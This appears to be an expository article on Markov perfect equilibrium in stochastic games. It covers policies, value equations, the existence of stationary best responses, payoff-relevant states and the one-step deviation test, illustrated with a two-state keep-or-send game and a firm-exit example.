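# Markov perfect equilibrium in stochastic games: best responses, existence and deterministic equilibria

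## Stochastic games, policies and the definition of equilibrium

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several decision-makers who act over many rounds in a situation that changes as they act. In each round, the players see the current state and each picks an action. The state and the actions together determine every player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every player follows a policy that depends only on the current state, and no player could do better, from any state, by changing only their own policy. Economists use the idea to study firms that compete for years over prices or capacity. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, also list advertising and fisheries as applications. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity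 of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, add network security and political economics.

A stochastic game has several players, like a one-shot game, and runs over multiple periods, like a single-player Markov decision process.

### One player with a future, several players without one

The one-player model is the Markov decision process. In state s the player picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The player wants to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward received t rounds from now is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. The difficulty is that an action with a low immediate reward may lead to a better state.

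Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) describes a one-round matrix game in which each of n players has a finite set of actions, and every combination of actions fixes a payment to each player. The players choose at the same time and may randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a list of choices, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own choice.

Matching pennies is the usual small example of a game whose equilibrium requires randomness. Two players each show one side of a coin; player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Whatever they show, one player would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium. If both toss their coins fairly, each player's expected payoff is 0 whichever side they show, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and this is the equilibrium.

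### The stochastic game

Put a matrix game in every state of a Markov decision process, and let the players' joint choice drive the transitions. The result is a stochastic game, with these ingredients:

- players i = 1, …, n;
- a finite set of states s;
- for each player i, a finite set of actions aᵢ, which may differ from state to state (a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) holds one action for each player);
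- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player, which may depend on everybody's actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a);
- a discount factor γ.

Every player sees the current state before choosing an action, and sees all players' actions afterwards. The model reduces to a Markov decision process when there is only one player, and to a repeated matrix game when there is only one state, as Subramanian and colleagues note. If there is only one state and γ = 0, only the current round counts, and Deng and colleagues use this to recover the ordinary one-round game.

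Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, gave each player a separate discount factor and had the players minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the signs. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, used no discount factor but assumed that the game has a positive chance of stopping in every round. This has the same effect as discounting, because if a game stops with probability 1 − γ after each round, the expected undiscounted total of the rewards equals the expected sum discounted by γ in a game that never stops. A discount factor of 3/4 therefore corresponds to a game that lasts four rounds on average.

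### The keep-or-send game

A stochastic game with two players, two states and a discount factor of 3/4 is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The example comes from *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005).

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
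| 1 | player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In each state, only one player has a real choice, and the other is given a single dummy action to fit the general definition. The rules are also deterministic, so any randomness in play must come from the players.

Player 1's best reward is 3 a round, received in state 2 as long as player 2 keeps. Player 2's best reward is also 3, but player 2 receives it only once each time player 1 sends. To receive it again, player 2 must give up a reward of 1 to send play back to state 1, and then hope that player 1 sends again.

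### Policies

A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy" and a reward a "payoff". They often write the discount factor as δ, while writers on reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards) use γ. Garrido-Merchán (2026) translates between the two vocabularies in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and identifies the difference in discount factor symbols as the most common source of confusion.

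Policies differ in the information they may depend on. The history at round t is the record so far, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), and a history-dependent policy assigns action probabilities to every possible history. In the keep-or-send game, "send until player 2 has kept once, and from then on always keep" is such a policy for player 1. A Markov policy may depend only on the current state and the round number, as in "send in the first ten rounds, keep afterwards". A stationary policy may depend only on the current state, so it consists of one list of probabilities πᵢ(aᵢ | s) for each state, such as "in state 1, send with probability 1/2". The policy is deterministic if all those probabilities are 0 or 1, and mixed otherwise.

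Each class contains the next, and the last is finite. A player with A actions in each of S states has A to the power S deterministic policies, so three actions and ten states give 59,049. In the keep-or-send game, each player has two deterministic policies, so there are four deterministic joint policies.

A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) consists of one policy for each player, and the players randomize independently. This independence matters when comparing papers, because Zinkevich and colleagues also allow a referee who draws a joint action and privately tells each player what to do. If no player gains by disobeying, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Every Markov perfect equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but many correlated equilibria are not possible without the referee.

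### Values and action values

Fix a stationary joint policy π. Player i's value from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards when play starts there:

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Nobody computes it by adding up an infinite series. The usual route goes through the action value, which is what player i expects from taking action aᵢ now and returning to π from the next round on:

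Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π) = E[ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Vᵢ(s′; π) ].

The average here runs over the other players' actions in the current round and over the next state s′. (Some authors, Zinkevich and colleagues among them, define an action value for each joint action and leave the averaging for later.) The value of a state is then the average of its action values, weighted by the player's own probabilities:

Vᵢ(s; π) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π), summed over player i's actions aᵢ.

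Substituting one formula into the other gives each player a set of linear equations, one per state, with the values as unknowns. Fink proved that these equations always have exactly one solution. The proof relies on the discount factor γ being below 1, which makes each state's own coefficient larger in absolute value than all the others in its equation combined. A linear system with that property is always nonsingular.

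Under the joint policy in which player 1 sends in state 1 and player 2 keeps in state 2, play never leaves state 2 once it gets there. Player 1 collects 3 in every round there, so V₁(2) = 3 + ¾V₁(2), which gives V₁(2) = 12. In state 1, player 1 gets nothing and play moves to state 2, so V₁(1) = 0 + ¾ × 12 = 9. For player 2, the same steps give V₂(2) = 1 + ¾V₂(2), so V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6.

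In state 2, keeping is worth 1 + ¾ × 4 = 4 to player 2, the value just found, while sending is worth 0 + ¾ × 6 = 4.5. So player 2 would gain by sending once and then going back to keeping, and would gain more by sending every time. With player 1 also sending, V₂(2) = ¾V₂(1) and V₂(1) = 3 + ¾V₂(2), so V₂(2) = 36/7, or about 5.14.

When players move at the same time and randomise, the only extra step is to average over their actions first. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum example with discount factor γ = 0.9 and two states, 0 and 1, which alternate whatever the players do. In state 0 they play matching pennies. In state 1 player 1 receives 0 or 3 for the first action and 2 or −1 for the second, depending on whether player 2 chooses the first or second action. Suppose that in both states player 1 picks the first action with probability 0.8 and player 2 does so with probability 0.25. Player 1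 then expects −0.3 on each visit to state 0 and 1.75 on each visit to state 1. Player 1's values satisfy V₁(0) = −0.3 + 0.9V₁(1) and V₁(1) = 1.75 + 0.9V₁(0), so V₁(0) is about 6.711 and V₁(1) is about 7.789.

Those numbers describe the pair of policies, and player 1's score is high in large part because player 2 plays badly. Player 1 can guarantee at most 4.737 from state 0 against an opponent who responds as well as possible. Game theorists call this maximum "the value of the game".

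Differences in scale can also mislead readers. Many game theorists, including Subramanian and colleagues, multiply every value by 1 − γ so that values stay within the range of the one-round rewards. On that scale, player 1's value of 12 in the keep-or-send game becomes 3. The factor doesn't change any comparison between policies, but it does change the meaning of an error of 0.1, for example.

### The equilibrium condition

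Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i. A stationary joint policy π is a Markov perfect equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′ of player i.

The left side is what player i gets from its current policy, and the right side is what it would get by switching to πᵢ′ while the other players' policies stay fixed. A policy that meets this condition in every state is a best response from every state. The joint policy worked out above fails the condition for player 2 in state 2, where always sending brings 5.14 and keeping brings only 4. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε from any state by switching policy.

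Deng and colleagues let πᵢ′ range over stationary policies only. This restriction does not weaken the definition of equilibrium, because a player whose opponents ignore history gains nothing by using a history-dependent policy.

A Markov perfect equilibrium must hold from every state, including states that play never reaches. Suppose the keep-or-send game starts in state 1, player 1 always keeps and player 2 always sends. Player 1 earns 1 a round, worth 4 in total, and would get 0 by sending, because player 2 would send play straight back. Player 2 gets 0 and can't change that, since play never reaches state 2. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts in state 1. It is not a Markov perfect equilibrium, because if play reached state 2, player 2 would get 0 by sending and 4 by keeping. Player 1 keeps because of a threat that player 2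 would have no reason to carry out, and if player 2 kept instead, player 1 could get 9 by sending. Takahashi separately defined an equilibrium of the game from one given starting state and an equilibrium of the stochastic game as a whole, which must hold from every starting state.

Terminology in the literature is looser than this. "Stationary Nash equilibrium", "stationary equilibrium policy" and "Nash policy" often mean exactly a Markov perfect equilibrium, but some authors require best responses only from one starting state, or on average over a random one. If the random start gives every state a positive probability, the two conditions are equivalent, because a player facing fixed stationary opponents always has a policy that is best from every state. If it leaves out some states, the condition is weaker, and the example above shows how much weaker it can be.

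Some economists use the term more broadly. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, decide separately for each period which parts of the past a policy may use, so their Markov policies can change with the date. Their definition includes stationary equilibria, but it also includes equilibria whose policies change over time, for example as the last round of a game approaches.

### Where the concept and its name come from

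The model predates the name "Markov perfect equilibrium" by more than thirty years. Shapley introduced it in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version had two players with exactly opposed interests and a positive chance of ending at every step, and he showed that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi, in separate articles, extended the result to any number of players with any rewards, and both called the solution an "equilibrium point". Fink, who had in mind firms competing for a market, proved that an equilibrium in stationary policies always exists when states and actions are finite, and Takahashi allowed infinitely many actions.

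The present name came from the economics of oligopoly, markets with only a few sellers. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, studied two firms that take turns to set their output, each committed to its choice for two periods. The state is the rival's current output, and a policy is a reaction to it. They called a pair of such reactions a Markov perfect equilibrium if each maximises its firm's discounted profit "starting in any state", and referred readers to their 1982 paper for a fuller motivation. "Perfect" comes from subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' policies must be best responses after every possible history, even those the policies would never produce. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988), published in *Econometrica*, allowed the firms to randomise, whereas the 1987 article had considered only deterministic reactions.

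## Choosing the state, and why policies can ignore history and time

The claim that Markov perfect equilibria are memoryless combines a theorem with a definition. The theorem says that if a player's opponents look only at the current state, the player has no better response that uses more than the current state. The definition excludes policies with memory, even though players who use memory can often reach other equilibria. Both depend on what the modeller includes in the state. A poor choice can make policies look like an equilibrium when they aren't, or let policies depend on memory by recording past play in the state.

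### Why a stationary best response is enough

Suppose the game has finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, and everyone except player i follows a stationary policy. Then player i has a deterministic stationary policy that is a best response from every state. No other policy, even one that uses the full history, gives player i a higher value from any state.

The proof starts by folding the other players into the rules of the game. Average player i's rewards and the transition probabilities over the others' actions a₋ᵢ:

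r̄(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The result is a one-player Markov decision process, called the induced decision problem. Neither formula contains the round number or anything from earlier rounds, so given the current state, the past doesn't affect player i's rewards or the transitions. In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 1 sends with probability 1/2 whenever play is in state 1. Then in state 1, player 2 receives an average reward of 1.5, and play moves to state 2 with probability 1/2.

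The next step finds the best achievable values. Let v be any guess at what each state is worth, and define the Bellman operator T by

(Tv)(s) = max over aᵢ of [ r̄(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) v(s′) ].

If two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state, then for each action the two brackets differ by at most γd, because the probabilities sum to 1. The largest bracket can't change by more than the bracket that changes most, so Tv and Tw also differ by at most γd. An operator that shrinks distances by a fixed factor is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, a v* with Tv* = v*. In the example, v*(1) = 4.8 and v*(2) = 4. In state 2, keeping is worth 1 + ¾ × 4 = 4, and sending is worth ¾ × 4.8 = 3.6.

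It remains to show that no policy of any kind can beat v*. Let player i do anything at all after the history hₜ. The fixed-point equation takes the best available action, so whatever player i does,

E[ rₜ + γ v*(sₜ₊₁) | hₜ ] ≤ v*(sₜ).

Multiply this by γᵗ, take expectations and add up the first T rounds. The v* term on the left in each round cancels against the one on the right in the next round, which leaves

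The expected discounted reward from rounds 0 to T − 1, plus γᵀ times the expected value of v* at the state reached after T rounds, is at most v*(s₀): E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1} ] + γᵀ E[ v*(state after T rounds) ] ≤ v*(s₀).

As T grows, the term with γᵀ goes to zero, so the policy is worth at most v*(s₀). If player i instead picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the fixed-point equation, every inequality becomes an equality, and this stationary policy is worth exactly v*(s₀) from every starting state. In the example, player 2 can't get more than 4 from state 2, even with a plan to keep for seven rounds, send twice and then react to player 1's actions.

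An equilibrium among stationary policies therefore remains an equilibrium when players may use any policy. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) uses this fact to justify considering only Markov policies in a model of research teams. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because after any history that ends in state s, the rest of the game is the same as a new game that starts in s, and each player's policy is a best response there too.

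Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed, not while they are all learning. If their policies change with the round number on a known schedule, player i still has a Markov best response, but it may have to depend on the round number as well as the state.

Randomising once, before play starts, also breaks the assumption. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to always keep or always send. Each policy is stationary, but the mixture isn't, because player 1's past actions reveal the future ones. If play starts in state 2, player 2 doesn't know how the coin fell. Sending is worth ¾ × ½ × 6.86, or about 2.57, and keeping for ever is worth 4. If play starts in state 1 and player 1 sends, player 2 arrives in state 2 knowing how the coin fell, and sending is worth 5.14. So player 2's best action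 in state 2 depends on how play got there.

### What memory can add

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they repeat this game forever, there is only one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. But if the players value the future enough, it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both to follow a trigger policy (cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever). This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each player now faces an opponent whose policy depends on history.

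Maskin and Tirole call this kind of behaviour "bootstrapping": each player conditions on part of the past only because the others do. Economists developed Markov perfect equilibrium because dynamic games tend to have so many equilibria, and course notes from MIT describe it as a "drastic refinement" of subgame-perfect equilibrium. The usual argument for the restriction is that players should behave the same way in situations with the same future. He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, point out that with discounted rewards, any two continuations from the same state offer the players identical payoffs. Stationary policies are therefore a natural choice, though other policies are not necessarily irrational.

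Equilibrium behaviour can depend on the past even when the past affects nobody's payoffs. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) gives an example in which an incumbent shop faces a new potential competitor in every period. The entrant sees only what happened in the previous period and decides whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent either accommodates it or fights. Suppose the incumbent fights half the time, whatever has happened before. Every entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, so entrants can enter more often after an accommodation than after a fight or a period without entry. If the two entry probabilities differ by c/(δ(1 + c)), where c is the cost of fighting and δ the incumbent's discount factor, the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating. With c = 1 and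 δ = 0.9, the gap is 5/9. Everyone is then playing a best response, although entry depends on the previous period. Each entrant also has a best response that ignores the past, as the theorem requires, but it is one of many.

This equilibrium is fragile. If each player receives a small random payoff shock that only that player sees, the incumbent will almost always have a single best action. The next entrant sees only the current period, so the incumbent has no reason to react to earlier periods, and entrants then have no reason to react to the previous period either. With small enough shocks, the incumbent accommodates and every entrant enters. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that in general only Markov equilibria survive such shocks if one player moves at a time and all players but at most one have bounded memory. Their argument doesn't extend to games with simultaneous moves, such as the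 repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can each react to the past because the other is doing so at the same moment.

### The payoff-relevant state

In a textbook stochastic game, the list of states comes with the rules. Anyone who models a real market has to draw it up, and Maskin and Tirole observed that researchers mostly did so case by case. Their own method starts from complete histories and sorts them into groups, with the requirement that policies treat all the histories in a group alike. A grouping is consistent if any two histories in the same group meet two conditions:

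- the players have the same actions available, both now and after any further play;
- as long as all the other players respect the grouping, each player ranks their own continuation policies, and lotteries over them, in the same way after both histories.

Putting every history in its own group is always consistent, but it discards no information. Maskin and Tirole proved that there is exactly one coarsest consistent grouping, and the payoff-relevant state is the group in it that contains the current history. The coarsest grouping is unique because merging two consistent groupings gives another consistent one, since each player needs to remember less when the other players remember less.

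The proof that all players share the same grouping assumes that players who move at the same time affect one another's choices. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, player 1 picks A, B or C, and players 2 and 3 then move without affecting each other. Player 2 faces the same problem after A and B, and player 3 faces the same problem after B and C, so their groupings differ. Maskin and Tirole's uniqueness proof also does not cover infinite action sets or players who can't condition on the date. *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* (Greinecker, 2009) gives a proof that covers both.

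Nobody has to search through all possible groupings to use the idea. Two histories h and h′ belong together if they leave the same actions available and if, for each player i, there are a number α > 0 and a function β such that

uᵢ(h′, f) = α uᵢ(h, f) + β(a₋ᵢ) for every possible future f.

Here uᵢ is player i's total payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions in the current round. The extra term may depend on those actions, because player i can't influence them, but not on the others' later actions, which could be responses to player i's current choice.

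In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two histories of the same length differ only in the rewards already collected. They pass the test with α = 1 and β equal to the difference in those rewards, so all histories of the same length belong in one group. Histories of different lengths also pass, with a power of the discount factor as α. Maskin and Tirole allow a group to span several dates when the game looks the same from every period, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a single state. If the rules repeat in a cycle, as with the seasons, the payoff-relevant state includes the position in the cycle.

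The test can discard even a variable that affects profits. Suppose a market permanently doubles in size, and every firm's future profits double with it, whatever the firms do. The firms' decisions stay the same (α = 2), so market size is not part of the payoff-relevant state.

### States that are too coarse or too fine

A state is too coarse when it omits something that still affects rewards or transitions. Suppose that in the keep-or-send game, keeping pays player 2 the reward of 1 only in the first round after each arrival in state 2, and player 1 again sends with probability 1/2. Player 2 should now keep once and then send, which is worth about 3.55 on arrival. This policy is not stationary in a model with only states 1 and 2. Among the policies that are, always keeping is worth 1, always sending is worth 3.27, and no mixture of the two reaches 3.3, so player 2 can improve on any of them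 by using history. The proof above fails at its first step because the reward for keeping in state 2 now depends on the past. Splitting state 2 into "just arrived" and "still here" fixes the model.

What the players know can matter as much as physical circumstances. In Wu's model, several researchers work on an idea that may be good or bad. A good idea yields a breakthrough at a rate proportional to their total effort, and a bad one never does. Everyone sees everyone's effort, so they share a belief p that the idea is good, which falls as they work without success:

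dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt,

where K is total effort and λ is the breakthrough rate per unit of effort. If they work at a pace that would produce a breakthrough from a good idea once a year on average, a fruitless year takes the belief from 50% to 27%. The whole history of effort affects future payoffs only through p, so p is the right state. Without it, the expected return on an hour of work would change while the state stayed the same.

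The opposite error is to add details to the state that affect neither rewards nor transitions. For example, the state in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could be the last round's pair of actions, which gives four states, with play beginning in the state for mutual cooperation. The trigger policy then becomes "cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect in the other three states", because one defection leads to mutual defection in every later round. This policy depends only on the current state. If the players are patient enough, it is also a best response from all four states, so it meets the formal definition of a Markov perfect equilibrium in the enlarged game. But each pair of actions gives the same rewards and transitions in all four states, so they merge into one under Maskin and Tirole's test, and constant defection is the only equilibrium left.

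It is reasonable to study such policies under a different name, as Doraszelski and Escobar (2011) do with state strategy equilibrium, in which players condition on summary statistics of past play. Past actions also belong in the payoff-relevant state whenever they still affect a player's payoffs. For instance, if a firm has to pay to change its price, its last price affects what it will earn from each price it could set today.

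The test is all-or-nothing, so a tiny difference in payoffs can change its result. If last round's actions changed this round's rewards by a tiny amount, and by different amounts for cooperating and defecting, the four states would no longer merge and the trigger policy would count as Markov. Maskin and Tirole answer that minor causes should have minor effects, so an analyst should look only at equilibria close to those of the game without the tiny difference. They proved that for almost all finite-horizon games with a given grouping, every Markov perfect equilibrium has a close counterpart in any game with slightly different payoffs, so such equilibria usually exist. A claimed equilibrium in which behaviour changes sharply with a variable that hardly affects payoffs is therefore better read as an equilibrium with memory.

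### When the clock belongs in the policy

Stationary policies suit discounted games because the future looks the same from every round. This is no longer true when the players know which round is last. They can then work backwards by finding an equilibrium of the last round, adding its discounted values to the rewards of the round before, and repeating. Here are the results for the original keep-or-send game with γ = ¾. The numbers are values to the player who has the choice.

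| Rounds left | State 1, player 1: keep | State 1, player 1: send | Choice | State 2, player 2: keep | State 2, player 2: send | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | keep | 1 | 0 | keep |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | send | 1.75 | 0 | keep |
| 3 | 2.69 | 3.94 | send | 2.31 | 2.81 | send |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.27 | keep | 3.11 | 3.23 | send |
| 5 | 3.96 | 2.21 | keep | 3.43 | 2.43 | keep |

With three rounds left, player 2 gives up a reward of 1 and sends, because player 1 will send again in the next round and player 2 will collect 3. With two rounds left, sending would bring player 2 nothing, since player 1 keeps in the last round. The best action in state 2 changes with the number of rounds left, so no stationary policy can describe it. Adding the number of rounds left to the state restores stationarity, but a ten-round version of this game then needs 20 states instead of two.

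When players' choices are worked out backwards from the last round, they can still depend on history if some round has several equilibria. The players could pick a good equilibrium after cooperation and a bad one after defection, rewarding or punishing events that no longer affect payoffs. Maskin and Tirole rule this out by requiring the same choice after all histories in a group.

Policies can also need to depend on time in a game with no last round. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, lets each player assign the rounds any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Ordinary discounting is one case, even if players have different discount factors, and a plain average over n rounds is another. Neyman proved that every finite stochastic game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' policies depend only on the current state and the weights on the remaining rounds,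 rescaled to sum to 1. The proof uses standard methods, including the cancelling sum from the best-response theorem above, but Neyman knew of no earlier direct reference for the result.

Suppose that the current round carries a share ω of a player's remaining weight. The value of the game from state s in round t, on the scale of a weighted average, then satisfies

y(s, t) = max over aᵢ of [ ω r̄(s, aᵢ) + (1 − ω) Σ P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) y(s′, t + 1) ],

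where the averages r̄ and P̄ use the other players' policies for that round. Under discounting, ω equals 1 − γ in every round, the rescaled weights never change, and the equilibrium policies are stationary. For an average over n rounds, ω is 1 divided by the number of rounds left, so the policies count down.

If round t has weight proportional to 1/t², the best action can depend on the date even when the state is the same. The first round carries 61% of the total weight, and the second carries 39% of what remains after the first. Suppose a player can take either a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 in every later round, a choice Neyman uses in another example. The player should take the immediate reward if the choice comes in round 1, but wait if it first comes in round 2.

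These results assume that everyone knows the weights exactly. Neyman mainly studies policies that stay close to optimal for a whole range of similar weights. A single decision-maker can still use a Markov policy for this. But in the Big Match, a two-player zero-sum game that Gillette introduced in 1957, a player may need the full history of play to do nearly as well as possible over all long horizons. When the rewards so far have favoured some of the possible weightings, a policy with memory can adjust later play to protect its performance under the others.

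## Checking that each policy is a best response from every state

Testing a proposed equilibrium only requires checking each action available to each player in each state, not every alternative policy. For a player with three actions in each of ten states, this takes 30 comparisons, even though the player has 59,049 deterministic policies.

### The one-step test

To test a joint policy π, go through the players one at a time. For player i:

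1. Fix the other players' policies, and average player i's rewards and the transition probabilities over their actions. This gives the induced decision problem, with rewards r̄(s, aᵢ) and transition probabilities P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ).
2. Find player i's values Vᵢ(s) under the policy being tested, by solving the linear equations, one per state.
3. Use these values to compute the action value of every action in every state, including the actions that the policy never picks: Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = r̄(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′).
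4. Check that Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every action in every state.

Player i's policy is a best response from every state if and only if the inequality always holds. The joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when every player's policy meets this condition.

A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the probabilities with which the player chooses each action. So if no action value exceeds the state's value, every action the player uses must have an action value equal to the state's value. An equivalent test is therefore whether, in every state, the player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest action value. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, call policies with this property "one-step optimal".

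### Why one step is enough

The test also detects gains that require changing more than one action. For example, a player might gain by giving up a reward now to reach a state where a different action brings a large reward, even though neither change helps on its own from the current state. The second change must then improve the player's outcome when play starts in the later state, and the test detects this because it covers that state too.

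The proof makes this exact. Write gᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s) for the one-step gain, which is what player i gains by taking action aᵢ once in state s and then going back to the old policy. Now let player i switch to any other policy, even one that uses the full history. The other players' policies are stationary, so after any history that ends in state sₜ, the action aₜ brings an expected reward plus discounted old value of exactly Qᵢ(sₜ, aₜ). It follows that

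E[ rₜ + γVᵢ(sₜ₊₁) − Vᵢ(sₜ) ] = E[ gᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Multiply by γᵗ and add up all the rounds. The value terms cancel in pairs, as they did in the proof that a stationary best response exists, and only the rewards and the starting value remain:

(new value from s₀) − Vᵢ(s₀) = E[ gᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ gᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² gᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The expectation on the right is over play under the new policy, so the total gain from a deviation is the discounted sum of its one-step gains, each measured against the old policy's values. If no one-step gain is positive, the sum can't be positive either, so no deviation of any kind improves on the old policy.

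Conversely, suppose that some action has a positive one-step gain in state s. Player i can then take that action whenever play is in s and follow the old policy in all other states. In those other states the one-step gains average to zero, so the new policy is better from s and no worse from any other state. In the keep-or-send game, when player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, player 2's one-step gain from sending in state 2 is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. If player 2 always sends, play that starts in state 2 returns there every second round, so the total gain is 0.5 × (1 + 9/16 + (9/16)² + …) = 8/7. Adding this to 4 gives the 5.14 found earlier.

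Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, reaches the same result with a different argument. If a policy passes the test, its values satisfy the fixed-point equation of the induced decision problem, so they are the best achievable. Economists call this result the one-shot deviation principle.

Deng and colleagues use a slightly different test, in which a player switches permanently to one action in one state. If play starts in that state, the formula above shows that the gain from the switch is the one-step gain multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to the state under the new policy. That number is at least 1, because the starting round counts as a visit, and at most 1/(1 − γ). The two tests therefore agree on whether a policy passes, though the gains they measure can differ a lot in size.

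Both the principle and its proof rely on discounting. If players cared only about their average reward over an infinite future, changing one action in one round would not change any player's average, so a player who always picked the worst action would pass a test that checks only one-time changes.

### The continuation game

The test looks at one player at a time, but it can also be stated for all players together. Given a joint policy π, define a one-round game at each state s, in which the joint action a pays player i

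rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; π).

This is the continuation game at s. If the others follow π, player i's expected payoff is Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) from action aᵢ and Vᵢ(s) from following π too. No player can gain by deviating in this one-round game exactly when every player passes the one-step test at s. So π is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every state, its action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the continuation game.

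*A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) uses this equivalence to carry results from one-round games to stochastic games. When there are infinitely many states, He and Sun work with the same recursive form. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) extends it to players with private information. The players' strategies in the one-round game must then form a Bayes Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given what they know.

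The payoffs of the continuation game are action values, and replacing them with immediate rewards can give the wrong answer. Doraszelski and Escobar give an example of two firms in a market too small for both. Each round, each firm decides whether to exit or stay. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and neither firm earns anything while both are in the market. A firm that exits gets a one-time scrap value of 4.5 and nothing afterwards. A firm left alone earns 1 a round from the next round on, which is worth 10 at the start of that round.

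Take the joint policy in which each firm exits with probability 1/11 whenever both are present. Each firm's value is then 4.5, and the continuation game pays firm 1 the following amounts:

| Firm 1's action | Firm 2 exits | Firm 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| exit | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| stay | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 |

Staying is worth 1/11 × 9 + 10/11 × 4.05 = 4.5 on average, the same as exiting. The game is symmetric, so firm 2 is indifferent as well, and the joint policy is an equilibrium.

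The immediate reward is 4.5 for exiting and 0 for staying, whatever the other firm does, so the only Nash equilibrium of the reward game is for both firms to exit. This is not an equilibrium of the stochastic game, because if one firm is sure to exit, the other can get 9 by staying.

Checking only immediate rewards also gives the wrong answer in the keep-or-send game. In both states, the player with the choice gets 1 for keeping and 0 for sending, so the joint policy in which both always keep would pass the check. But player 1 gets only 4 from state 1 under that policy, and could get ¾ × 12 = 9 by sending.

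Comparing immediate rewards is enough to check a best response only in special cases. In Garrido-Merchán's alternating game, for example, the next state doesn't depend on anyone's action. Every joint action in a state therefore has the same discounted continuation value, so that value doesn't affect the comparison. The same is true of a repeated game with one state.

A continuation game's payoffs also depend on the joint policy. The exit game has another equilibrium, in which firm 1 always exits and firm 2 always stays. Firm 2's value is then 9, so if both firms stayed in one round, firm 2 would get 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, twice the 4.05 it would get in the first equilibrium.

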